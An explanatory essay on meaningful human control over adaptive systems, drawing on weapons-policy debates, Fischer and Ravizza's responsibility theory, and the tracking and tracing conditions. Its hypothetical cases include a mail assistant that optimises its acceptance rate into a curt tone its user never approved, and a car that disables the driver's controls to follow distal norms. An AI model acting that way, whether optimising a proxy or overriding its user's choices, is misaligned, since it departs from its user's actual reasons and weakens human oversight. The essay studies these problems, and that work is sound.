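# Meaningful human control over technologies that adapt to their users

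## What meaningful human control means and what makes a technology adaptive

Meaningful human control is the idea that people should stay in control of automated systems in a way that makes the systems respond to human reasons and leaves at least one person who can fairly take the blame or credit for what they do. Campaigners coined the phrase in 2013 for weapons that choose their own targets. Philosophers and engineers have since applied it to self-driving cars, medical software and artificial intelligence generally. Liu and Xu (2025) find in *Human-controllable AI* that it still lacks a definition everyone accepts.

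A technology is adaptive if its behavior changes after it has gone into use, in response to signals from its users or surroundings. Many everyday systems are adaptive, including keyboards, video feeds and personal assistants. The existing weapons that campaigners first used as examples, by contrast, left the factory with fixed programming. Adaptive systems are harder to control because they may act differently today than they did last month, when a person learned to use them, and because they learn partly from that person's own behavior.

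### From autonomous weapons to a general principle

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, called for a ban on weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. The British government answered such fears by promising that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, found that this promise excluded very little. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described a drone that finds a target and reports it to a supervisor, and then called it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire by itself. The ministry thought this could be legal. Some human always sets some parameters of a mission, so a promise of "human control" alone is compatible with almost any weapon.

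Article 36 asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks and set three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. A human must start the attack through a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before its meaning was settled. Heather Roff, who worked on the idea with Richard Moyes of Article 36 from 2014, recalls in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that Moyes privately called it a "political concept", meant to bring states to the negotiating table. It became a major theme of United Nations talks in 2014. But UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that speakers had begun to drop the words "over individual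 attacks", so one might mean control over a whole weapon system, another over its critical functions and a third over each strike. The phrase is ambiguous in the same way when applied to civilian technology, because a person may control each thing an adaptive system does but not how it learns, or the other way round.

### Why a person in the loop is not enough

Discussions of automation often describe human involvement in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out. Human Rights Watch used this idea to sort robotic weapons into three categories. A weapon with a human *in* the loop uses force only on a human command. A weapon with a human *on* the loop acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A weapon with the human *out of* the loop acts without any human input. The same terms apply to a hospital program that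 ranks patients by urgency. A nurse may have to approve each ranking, may step in only when something looks wrong, or may have no part once the program is running.

A person's place in the loop is a poor guide to what that person can actually do. Human Rights Watch acknowledged this when it counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was too limited to matter. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gave the well-known example of someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. That person is in the loop by any definition, since nothing happens until the button is pressed, but decides nothing. Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) uses this case as one of two premises for requiring meaningful human control. The other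 is that force applied by a machine with no human control is broadly unacceptable.

Like the person in the room with the light, a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range acts on a machine's signal, and everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, nevertheless count the pilot as in control because, unlike the person in the room, the pilot combines the signal with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the general situation, and judges whether this attack is lawful and appropriate. They also discuss the automatic defences against incoming missiles and rockets that at least 30 countries possess. Nobody presses a button for each target, but people set the rules of engagement, decide when to switch the system on, and watch it so that they can switch it off.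 On this view, pressing a button is not enough for control, and control does not require pressing one for every shot. Article 36 is stricter, and holds that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each call for fresh consideration of target and context.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) add two more ways a person can be involved without having meaningful control. The person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters more morally. Or they may intentionally affect the outcome but lack the mental capacity to respond well in the circumstances or a sound understanding of what the machine can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions, tracking and tracing, in place of having a human in the loop.

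The underlying worry is a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. For a weapon that picks its own targets, Human Rights Watch thought it difficult and arguably unfair to hold the commander, programmer or manufacturer liable, and impossible to punish the robot.

Ordinary judgements of blame do not follow the loop categories closely either. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports an experiment in which 260 people read about a hospital system that misclassified a patient, who then died. They gave the nurse operating the system very similar responsibility ratings whether the nurse was in the loop or on it, and the ratings differed greatly only when the nurse was out of the loop. A survey of opinion cannot settle what control requires, and this one used only one story about one hospital. But it suggests that a nurse with a nominal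 power to step in may attract about as much blame as one who approved the decision, which is a problem if that power was never real.

Roff argues that control lies in processes and rules that humans create and govern, and that it never required physical command of the weapon. Sensor-fuzed artillery shells show how this can work. The commander chooses a target area, and the shell searches it for anything that matches a programmed description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. A tractor or a school bus might match too. Article 36 argued that the commander can allow for this if the area is small and fixed and the time is short, because it is then possible to know what else might be there. But the description must also stay the same. If the shell revised it from one firing to the next, even a commander who knew the area perfectly would not know what the shell would hit.

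### Autonomy, interactivity and adaptivity

In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2023) argues that AI systems are special because of three properties of the artificial agents within them. He defines *autonomy* as an agent's capacity to adapt its own behaviour or way of operating without interference from its environment, particularly from humans. *Interactivity* means that the agent acts on its environment and can pick up signals from it. *Adaptivity* results from combining the two, so that the agent adapts its own functioning in response to those signals without anyone's intervention.

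He takes the three terms from Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), which defines them in less detail and more formally. The paper describes an agent by its states and the rules for moving between them. If *s* is the present state, *x* an input and *f* the transition rule, the next state is *f*(*s*, *x*). An interactive agent changes state in response to *x*, an autonomous agent can also change state without input, and an adaptable agent can change *f*.

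A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees is interactive. If it also has a clock that lowers the setting at eleven every night, it changes state without a signal from the room, which is enough for autonomy in Floridi and Sanders's sense, though hardly in van de Poel's. The thermostat is adaptive if it raises the threshold to 20 degrees after the owner has turned the dial up three evenings in a row, because it has then changed the rule by which it responds to cold.

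Floridi and Sanders add that whether something has these properties depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features that an observer chooses, or is able, to describe. To an engineer who can read the thermostat's memory, the threshold is a stored number that a fixed procedure updates. The resident, who sees only a dial and a warm or cold room, finds that the device has begun to follow a different rule. Both descriptions are correct, which matters a good deal for control because a change that is routine to someone with access to the code can baffle the person who lives with the result.

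Adaptive systems are not uncontrollable by definition. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) distinguish autonomy from the absence of control, since a machine can operate without human intervention and still be under human control. They object that official definitions tend to overlook adaptation. Of the twelve definitions of autonomous weapons they compared, only the French and the Chinese mention learning. In civilian law, the European Union's AI Act does include adaptation. As quoted in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, it covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the word "may" means that unchanging systems are covered too. Adaptation creates a practical difficulty for inspectors because a system that keeps learning in use is no longer quite the system they tested. Taddeo and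 Blanchard quote this point from a UNIDIR report when they discuss the legal review of new weapons.

### Four ways a system can change after release

People often say that a product "learns" or "updates itself" when they could mean any of at least four common processes, which put quite different people in charge.

The simplest kind of change is a new version from the maker, such as the revised driver-assistance software that Tesla sends to its cars over the internet. Tesla's engineers cause the change and can examine it most closely, since they can run the old and new versions side by side. Drivers learn about it from release notes and from what they notice on the road. On van de Poel's definition this is not adaptation, because humans step in to alter the system, although the engineers may well have used data from drivers to do it.

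When a technology continues to train on many users' data, more people contribute to the changes in its behavior. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, improves its word predictions partly this way. Phones compute small adjustments from what their owners type, and Google combines these into a shared model. Those users all influence the result, as does Google, which decides what the model should get better at. Google can measure the overall effect, but an individual user who sees that the suggestions have changed can't tell whose typing changed them.

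A stored profile or memory belongs to one user. ChatGPT can keep details from earlier conversations and use them in later ones, so the user's own remarks are the main cause of the change. The user can read and delete saved memories, which gives more insight than the keyboard offers, but the list does not show how much an entry affected a given answer. Outsiders see less of this kind of change than of the others. A tester who opens a fresh account gets a system without the memories, and so may never see the behaviour that a long-standing user gets every day.

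Adjustment within a session is the shortest-lived kind of adaptation. Someone who asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude for shorter answers will usually get them for the rest of the conversation, but the underlying model does not change. The user causes the adjustment, sometimes together with documents that the system reads for them. The user can inspect the conversation on the screen, though a gradual drift over a hundred messages is easy to miss. The adjustment does not carry over to a new conversation unless some form of memory has preserved it.

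One product can change in all four ways at once, and even a careful user may then not know which change caused an odd result. The right remedy depends on the cause. Deleting a memory does not reverse changes introduced by a new version, and a user who gave a poor instruction ten minutes ago can correct it more directly than by complaining to the maker.

### A mail assistant that learns from its user

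For example, an email assistant might read a user's incoming mail and draft replies, which she can send unchanged, rewrite or delete. The assistant counts each draft she sends unchanged as a success, records it in a profile specific to her, and writes later drafts more like the successful ones. It is interactive because it reads mail and produces text that she acts on, and adaptive because her choices change how it drafts. At first she is in the loop, because no reply goes out until she presses send. If she lets the assistant send routine replies after ten minutes unless she cancels them, she is on the loop. If she lets it answer invitations by itself while she is on holiday, she is out of the loop.

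Suppose that in the first month the assistant offers her twenty curt refusals and twenty warm ones. She sends eighteen of the curt drafts unchanged, an acceptance rate of 90 per cent, but only ten of the warm ones, or 50 per cent, because a kind letter to an old colleague needs details that the assistant does not have and she adds them herself. An assistant built to raise its acceptance rate will become curt, although the letters she rewrote were the ones she cared about most. She approved every message that went out, but she never approved the change in tone. If the drafts are good enough that she comes to press send from habit, she starts to resemble the person in the room with the light.

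Her case raises three questions about control. Does the assistant still follow her reasons, or only the traces of them in her clicks? Can she still understand and correct the assistant after it has changed in small, unannounced steps? And if she comes to prefer curt letters after a year of reading curt drafts, is that preference still her own?

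## The tracking and tracing conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for the user to control her mail assistant. Tracking requires the system to respond to human reasons, and tracing requires its behaviour to lead back to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. They adapted both conditions from a theory about individual people that the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in *Responsibility and Control* (1998).

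### Guidance control

*Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010) uses a pair of driving cases to distinguish two kinds of control. In the first, a driver steers a car right but could have steered it left. In the second, the driver also steers right, but the steering has a hidden fault that would have sent the car right in exactly the same way if the driver had tried to turn left. The driver never tries, so the fault plays no part in what happens. This driver lacks *regulative control*, the power to make the car go another way, but still has *guidance control*, because the car turns right as a result of the driver's own steering, not a sneeze or a seizure. Fischer holds that moral responsibility requires only guidance control.

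A person has guidance control over an action when the mechanism that produces it is the person's own and is moderately reasons-responsive. "Mechanism" here just means the way the action comes about, such as ordinary deliberation. A mechanism is reasons-responsive if it would at least sometimes lead to a different action when there was good reason for one.

*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) explains that moderate responsiveness to reasons has two parts, recognising reasons and reacting to them. Suppose a woman buys a concert ticket for $50 but would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it. One such case is not enough, because she might see that $5 million is too much but fail to see that $6 million is. The cases in which she would recognise a sufficient reason must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be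 moral ones. The requirement on reacting is much weaker. It is met if there is one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates and she acts differently because she has a sufficient reason to do so. Fischer and Ravizza thought this was enough because they believed reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any.

Critics have attacked both parts. The philosopher Alfred Mele described Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years and made him miss his daughter's wedding. Only a raging fire in the house would drive him out. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is morally responsible for staying at home, since his fear is strong but not irresistible, but add that he may still not deserve blame. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who recognises everyone's pain as a reason not to slap them, except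 one person's. Tony's mechanism seems to pass both tests, yet it seems unfair to hold him responsible for slapping that person, because he could not recognise the reason against it. One repair they consider is to require that the agent be able to recognise the reason actually present, as well as showing a good general pattern of recognising reasons.

These objections matter more for machines than for people. A mail assistant is not responsive just because a single extreme message could change its output. An assistant that can react to complaints about length may still be unable to react to news of a death.

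Ownership is the other half of guidance control. A hypnotist could give someone a perfectly reasons-responsive mechanism, and it would still not be that person's own. According to Fischer and Ravizza, people make a mechanism their own by "taking responsibility" for it, which has three parts:

- The person sees that their choices have effects in the world.
- The person sees that others may fairly respond to them with praise, blame or similar attitudes because of those effects.
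- The person holds both beliefs on the basis of suitable evidence.

Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, describes people acquiring these beliefs gradually through moral education, with no ceremony or declaration necessary. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin. The toss is random, but the person chose to rely on it and cannot blame it for the result.

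### Why the theory can cover machines

Other theories of responsibility would make human control over machines either impossible or pointless. Libertarians about free will believe that responsible people have a special power to act outside the ordinary chain of causes. Machines lack this power, so on this view handing a decision to a machine seems to remove responsibility for that decision. Free will sceptics think that nobody is ever responsible for anything, which leaves no difference between a system under control and one out of control.

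Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have a complete causal explanation. Early compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume thought it was enough for an action to come from the person's own desires and intentions, without coercion. This condition is too weak, because it implies that someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in control of what follows. Present-day compatibilists also require a capacity for rational control. They disagree about whether this capacity must include the freedom to do otherwise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Fischer and Ravizza among those who think responsibility doesn't depend on that freedom. Fischer wants an account that holds whether the laws of nature turn out to be deterministic or to leave a 1 per cent chance of something else. An engineer can therefore use his account without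 first settling the problem of free will.

Fischer and Ravizza wrote about processes inside a single person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory by drawing on work in philosophy and cognitive science that treats tools as possible parts of how people think and decide. If that is right, the mechanism that produces an email reply may include the user, the assistant and its designers. One can then ask whether this whole mechanism responds to reasons and whether it belongs to anybody. Readers who doubt that a mail program could be part of someone's mind can still accept the two conditions as requirements for good design, which is how Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present them. They take no position on whether Fischer and Ravizza's theory is the right one for people.

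### Tracking facts and reasons

Fischer and Ravizza's test for reacting to reasons is too weak for a machine, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven strengthen it with an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick wanted to explain why a true and justified belief can fall short of knowledge. In one example, rain interrupts the Wimbledon final, and the broadcaster shows last year's final, in which Federer beat Nadal. A viewer who thinks the match is live sees Federer serving for the match, switches off and concludes that he has won this year's final. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief was reasonable, but it was true only by luck.

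For a person *S* to know a proposition *P*, Nozick requires that:

1. *P* is true.
2. *S* believes that *P*.
3. If *P* were not true, *S* would not believe that *P*.
4. If *P* were true, *S* would believe that *P*.

The viewer fails condition 3, because the viewer would still have believed that Federer won even if he had lost after the rain. Conditions 3 and 4 are subjunctive conditionals, which describe what would happen in circumstances that may not be actual. The plain "if–then" of elementary logic cannot express them, because it counts as true whenever the "if" part is false. A belief that meets both conditions tracks the truth much as a thermometer tracks the temperature of a room.

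An instrument can stand between the person and the fact. Suppose that a soldier relies on a system to find out whether children are present at a target. It tracks that fact if it would report children if they were there and would not report them if they were not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then add a demand that has no counterpart in Nozick. The system must follow the relevant human reasons as well as the facts:

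- If the facts were different in a morally relevant way, the system would register the difference.
- If the relevant human moral reasons were different, the system would change what it does accordingly.

The full tracking condition requires a system under meaningful human control to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many models and devices separate the people from the effects. A mail assistant that mistakes a condolence letter for an advertisement fails to track the facts. It can also recognise the letter but fail to track its user's reasons, by replying curtly when she now wants to write warmly to the bereaved. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) treats tracking as a matter of degree, so a car can track its controllers' reasons more or less well.

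To show how a system can give good answers and still fail to track, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a program that sorts photographs of wolves and huskies. It would have to meet three requirements:

- When shown a wolf, it answers "wolf".
- If it were shown a husky, in any of a great variety of settings, it would not answer "wolf".
- If it were shown a wolf, in any of a great variety of settings, it would answer "wolf".

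The program comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, selected so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. It therefore labels a wolf in snow correctly, but it labels a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf on grass as a husky, so it fails both of the requirements about other settings. A test that used only wolves in snow and huskies on grass would not reveal this failure.

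The researchers tested whether people could detect the fault by showing ten of the classifier's answers, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Ten students trusted it to work well in the real world. After the students saw the same pictures with an explanation of which parts had determined each answer, only three still trusted it. The number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This was a small study of a deliberately simple fault, but it shows why the word "verifiably" matters. More than a third of these trained observers had trusted a classifier that relied on the wrong cue, and its mostly correct answers had given them little reason to doubt it.

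For tracking, the only fixed limit on the reasons a system follows is that they must be human. They may belong to designers, legislators or others instead of the person operating the system. A self-driving car can be under human control while it follows a public authority's traffic rules rather than its driver's eccentric reading of them. Which reasons count, and whose, is disputed.

The reasons need not be good either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack because it brings a military advantage. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control, since it does what the commander intends and the commander is plainly culpable. Such control is necessary for a system to be morally acceptable, but not sufficient. The example fits awkwardly with the tracking condition,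 which requires a system to respond to the *relevant* moral reasons, because the weapon does not respond to several that most people would call relevant. People who accept the condition can so still disagree about whether this weapon meets it.

### Tracing behaviour to a person who understands it

A driver who is too drunk to respond to anything on the road lacks guidance control at the moment of the crash. The driver is still responsible, having chosen while sober to drink before driving, knowing that it could cause an accident. Philosophers say that the responsibility *traces back* to that choice. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, the driver would have been just as incapable but not responsible. Fischer and Ravizza take such pairs of cases as evidence that responsibility depends partly on history, since two people can be in the same condition when they act and only one be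 to blame.

The drunk driver both makes the earlier choice and causes the later harm, but with an autonomous system these may involve different people, and a machine may make some of the decisions in between. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven approach this through a case from van den Hoven's earlier work. Modern airliners carry a collision avoidance system that coordinates with a nearby aircraft and steers out of danger. In a split-second emergency, the pilot defers to it by default. The pilot can override it, and there are rules for when to do so, for instance when the other aircraft's pilot has obviously overridden theirs. But a pilot may discover during the emergency that the cockpit provides no way to do what is needed.

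Van den Hoven argues that the pilot has a duty to check the working environment before entering it, or to have others check it. The check should establish whether the system will let the pilot do what a pilot ought to do. If the pilot could have checked but did not, and then cannot avoid a collision, the pilot is responsible because of that earlier failure, much like the driver who chose to drink.

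However, no pilot can check everything, and every pilot depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them did poor work and the pilot had no way of knowing, responsibility traces back to that person. Designers are obliged not to make the check impossible or unreasonably hard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users and operators in general also have a duty to find out whether a system responds to the reasons that apply to them before they rely on it.

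The full tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets both of these requirements:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects and their own role.

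The tracing condition requires the same person to understand what the system can do and to recognise that they are answerable for its use. Suppose that programmers know exactly what a weapon can and cannot do but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon's abilities because they lack training. Everyone may have acted in good faith, and all the necessary knowledge exists somewhere in the organisation. There is still a responsibility gap, because no one both knows the weapon's limits and feels answerable for its use.

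Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject Roorda's argument that NATO's existing targeting procedures will keep autonomous weapons under control. They agree that a commander can exercise control in advance, without approving each attack. But a procedure that makes the commander officially responsible does not guarantee that the commander understands the weapon or feels responsible for it. Tracing is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent an accident, as well as to identify a culprit after one.

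### How much delay tracking allows

Suppose that last year the mail assistant's user had no time to write references for former students, and the assistant learned a rule to refuse them. This year she has promised her department that she will write them. The promise gives her a new moral reason, but the assistant learns only from her corrections. The old rule starts with a weight of 1. Each time she replaces a refusal with an acceptance, the assistant multiplies the weight by 0.9, and it drops the rule once the weight falls below 0.5. The weight is still 0.53 after six corrections and falls to 0.48 after the seventh, so the assistant mishandles seven requests before it treats the eighth as she now wants.

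Whether the assistant tracked her reasons during those seven requests depends on what counts as the mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza test a mechanism by holding it fixed and considering how it would respond if the reasons were different. If the mechanism is the assistant with its present rule, it is unresponsive, because it refuses references whether or not she has made the promise. If the mechanism includes the procedure that changes the rules, it is responsive but slow. Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no worked-out theory of what makes a mechanism the same one, and they rely on intuition. Intuition may be good enough for human deliberation, but it doesn't clearly settle whether software that rewrites its own rules remains the same mechanism.

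Counting the learning procedure as part of the mechanism seems reasonable, since people also take time to change their habits, but the delay then has to be acceptable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for "sufficient" responsiveness and let the standard vary with the setting. A care robot, for example, should respond more readily to a user's distress than a robot in a shop. By the same reasoning, seven bad drafts that the user can rewrite before they go out are a nuisance but probably compatible with control. Seven refusals sent while the user is on holiday may lose a student a job. A device that regulates medication would plainly fail if a nurse had to correct it seven times before it followed a new dose limit.

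Average accuracy can hide the problem. If the assistant receives 100 requests after the promise and mishandles only the first seven, it is right 93 per cent of the time, but all its errors come directly after her reasons changed, which is when tracking makes a difference. The wolf classifier similarly did well as long as the wolves were shown in snow.

The fastest possible learning would not be best either. With a factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the assistant would need 69 corrections. With a factor of 0.4 it would need only one, but then she could erase a rule she still wanted by a slip of the finger or by making a single exception for a friend. A correction is sometimes poor evidence that her reasons have changed. Even at 0.9, the assistant needs at least seven corrections, and it gets none if it sends refusals without showing them to her. The weight then stays at 1 indefinitely.

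After seven corrections the assistant has stopped refusing, but it still has no record of her promise. If she promised to write only for students she taught herself, it may now agree to write for people she has never met, and she will have to start correcting it again. Letting her state the new rule directly would avoid much of this. So would keeping such requests away from the assistant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend a similar separation for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists, where the cars could have their own lanes.

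### Whether an understanding formed at release is enough

When the assistant goes on sale, its designer knows that each correction reduces a weight by a tenth. A year later, one user's copy refuses references and another's accepts them all, and the designer has seen neither copy. The designer may no longer understand the system in the way that tracing requires.

Philosophers have argued about a human version of this problem. In one case, a middle-aged man called Jeff treats people rudely and insensitively because, as a teenager, he set about turning himself into a jerk. Tracing would base his responsibility on the teenager's choice, but the teenager could hardly have foreseen the particular people he would mistreat decades later. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that many apparent cases of tracing fail because the person did not know enough at the earlier time. If so,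 philosophers must give up tracing, revise their view of what a responsible person has to know, or accept that people are responsible less often than they suppose. Fischer and Tognazzini reply in *Truth About Tracing* (2009) that the teenager need not have foreseen the particular incident, as long as he could reasonably have foreseen that kind of outcome. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, thinks the difficulty remains.

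The designer is more like the teenage Jeff than the drunk driver. Drunk driving carries a familiar risk that plays out within hours, whereas the assistant changes in small steps over months, in response to messages nobody has written yet. At release, the designer can foresee that copies will come to differ, that each will lag behind its user, and that a copy will keep any bad habit its user fails to correct. That covers a good deal if it is enough to foresee kinds of outcome, but the kinds must be fairly specific. Every designer of a learning system knows that it may come to do something unwanted, and knowing only that does not help anyone prevent it.

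The tracing condition is satisfied if somebody is *in a position to* understand the system now, even if that person predicted nothing at release. But the knowledge this takes tends to be divided between the designer, who knows how the weights change but not which rules this copy has learned, and the user, who knows her letters and her promise but not how the weights change. She may accept responsibility for every reply that goes out and still be badly wrong about what the assistant will do, like the commander who overestimates a weapon.

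A display of each rule and its weight, with a plain explanation of what a correction does, could bring that knowledge together in one person. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review in which tracing and tracking are among the most frequent conditions, quotes a similar recommendation from the engineers' association IEEE that adaptive and learning weapon systems should be able to explain their reasoning and decisions to human operators in understandable ways. With the display, the mail assistant's user could make the check that van den Hoven expects of a pilot. She could also work out how long the result will hold, since a rule with a weight of 1 will survive six more corrections, while a rule at 0.53 will disappear at the next one. One thorough check of a product with fixed programming might last for years, but she has to repeat hers as the weights change.

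The user may also have to take responsibility again. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, people take responsibility for a kind of mechanism, not for each action. If she accepted the assistant as her own in January, her acceptance covers its replies in June only if it is still the same kind of mechanism, and they give no rule for deciding whether it is. They allow that someone can later take responsibility for a mechanism that another person implanted without their consent, perhaps by finding out about it and accepting it. The user could do something similar by learning how the assistant has changed and choosing to keep it, but not for a change she has had no chance to notice.

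## Which reasons the system must follow, and whose

The mail assistant's user is about to send a two-line refusal to an old colleague who has just lost his job. She wants to clear her inbox before lunch, but she also wants to keep the friendship. Her employer wants short replies, and the colleague would be glad of a kind word. The tracking condition requires the assistant to respond to the relevant human moral reasons, but it doesn't specify which of these count or what the assistant should do when they conflict. The assistant also learns from what the user clicks, and only her wish to clear the inbox reliably shows up in those clicks.

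### Reasons close to an action and far from it

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) orders reasons by how closely they bear on what a system does. A *proximal* reason is close to a single action, such as the intention to brake now. A *distal* reason is further away, such as the plan to get home safely or the duty to obey traffic law. Distal reasons usually come earlier and are more complex. The plan to get home, for example, breaks down into taking a certain road, which breaks down into turning, braking and accelerating. The ranking depends on the order of the reasons, not on how long the system takes to respond. A Mars rover responds about 14 minutes late to an operator's wish to steer round a crater, but that wish is still the most proximal reason at work.

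A single action can have reasons ranging from proximal (immediate) to distal (more remote). A car turns right because its driver wants to leave the motorway, but also because she wants to get home, sleep well and do her job properly the next day. Drivers typically supply the proximal reasons, while governments supply distal ones through laws. Someone can also have a distal reason without any proximal ones. A train passenger wants to arrive by nine but has no intentions about speed or braking, and people who hand a task to a machine are often in the same position.

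Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to dual-mode cars, which a person can drive or can supervise while the car drives itself. In 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time, turned if he had turned the wheel, and given him back control if he had touched the pedals. It was therefore responsive to all his proximal reasons, but not to his plan to arrive safely.

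The car failed to follow that plan in two ways. Its sensors missed the lorry. Earlier, when the driver did not react to several warnings to take the wheel, the car had no way to fall back on his general aim, for instance by slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane. Tesla's defence was that he had not supervised the car properly. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that the design let him stop looking after his own safety, though the car could not reliably do it for him. Making the car do so reliably would require more automation, so on their account more automation can sometimes increase human control.

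They sketch two rules that such a car might follow:

1. Set aside any proximal reason that clashes with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, follow the most proximal.

Two invented drivers illustrate the rules. Lucy distrusts her autopilot and drives herself home through thick fog. The car lets her, until it detects a wreck she has not seen and swerves around it, because her plan to get home safely takes priority over her intention to drive straight on. John reaches the same wreck on autopilot and would rather not stop. His car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

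Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that cars could follow different rules from John's and give drivers more freedom, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should follow. But John's case also shows a weakness in the rules, because a reason's distance from an action is a poor measure of its moral weight. Under the same rules, an employer's policy of hundred-word replies would override the user's wish to write a longer letter to a bereaved friend, because the policy is more general. Whoever decides which general rules go on the scale gains a great deal of control over everyone else.

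### What moves a person and what counts in favour

The items on this scale are mostly intentions, plans and norms. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that these are not strictly reasons, so the tracking condition is ambiguous. A *motivating* reason is the reason for which someone acts, and on a standard view it consists of a belief and a desire. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Suppose Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. People can also get the facts right but misjudge which actions those facts support. Both kinds of reason occur at every point on the scale, since a driver can be wrong about the next turning or about her whole career.

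Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful human control must track normative reasons. The tracking condition gets much of its appeal from theories of personal responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza's, which explain why someone with an irresistible addiction is not in control. The addict has plenty of motivating reasons, including a strong desire for the drug and a true belief that taking it will bring a high, but cannot act on the good reasons to stop. So if people control their actions by responding to reasons, those reasons must be normative. These theories therefore do not support the view that a system is under meaningful human control merely because it follows its user's motives.

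The normative reading also settles a case that the original account handled awkwardly, in which a commander uses an autonomous weapon for an attack that breaks the laws of war. On this reading, the weapon fails the tracking condition no matter how well it follows the commander's motives.

The normative reading, however, may give a system reason to override its user's bad choices. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The trip is a terrible idea, but it is far from obvious that the car should refuse. One remedy is a moral operational design domain, a stated range of situations, duties and prohibitions within which a system is meant to act. It could forbid the car to drive across lawns except in an emergency, and it could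 also prevent the car from assessing the passenger's choice of destination. The car would then take the gambler to the casino. This protects his freedom, but only because the designers have decided in advance that the car should disregard some good reasons.

Veluwenkamp identifies another problem with using the tracking condition to decide who is responsible. Some reasons are *agent-relative*, meaning that they refer to the person who has them. For example, a woman may have a reason to visit someone because he is her father. Other reasons are *agent-neutral*, such as the fact that a visit would make somebody happy. If all moral reasons are agent-neutral, as classical utilitarianism holds, then a car's operator and its designer have the same moral reasons, and the fact that the car follows them doesn't show which of the two is in control.

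Defenders of the account could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this would put them at odds with many moral theories. Or they could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, and look for a new justification. Veluwenkamp prefers to let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible, so that tracking concerns only whether the system follows the right reasons. This suits adaptive systems well, because a keyboard that has learned from millions of people does not follow any one person's reasons, but its maker may still be answerable for it.

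### What a system can learn from behaviour

Veluwenkamp addresses which reasons a system should follow but leaves open how a machine could identify them. To identify a normative reason, a system that observes only behaviour must infer from a click what moved the user, and then whether that motive was a good one.

Even inferring a user's motive can be impossible, however much data the system has. The mail assistant's user sends 90 per cent of its curt drafts unchanged. She may like curt letters, or she may be too busy to improve them. If she would accept 90 per cent in either case, each new acceptance is equally likely under both explanations, so by Bayes' rule it does not change the odds between them.

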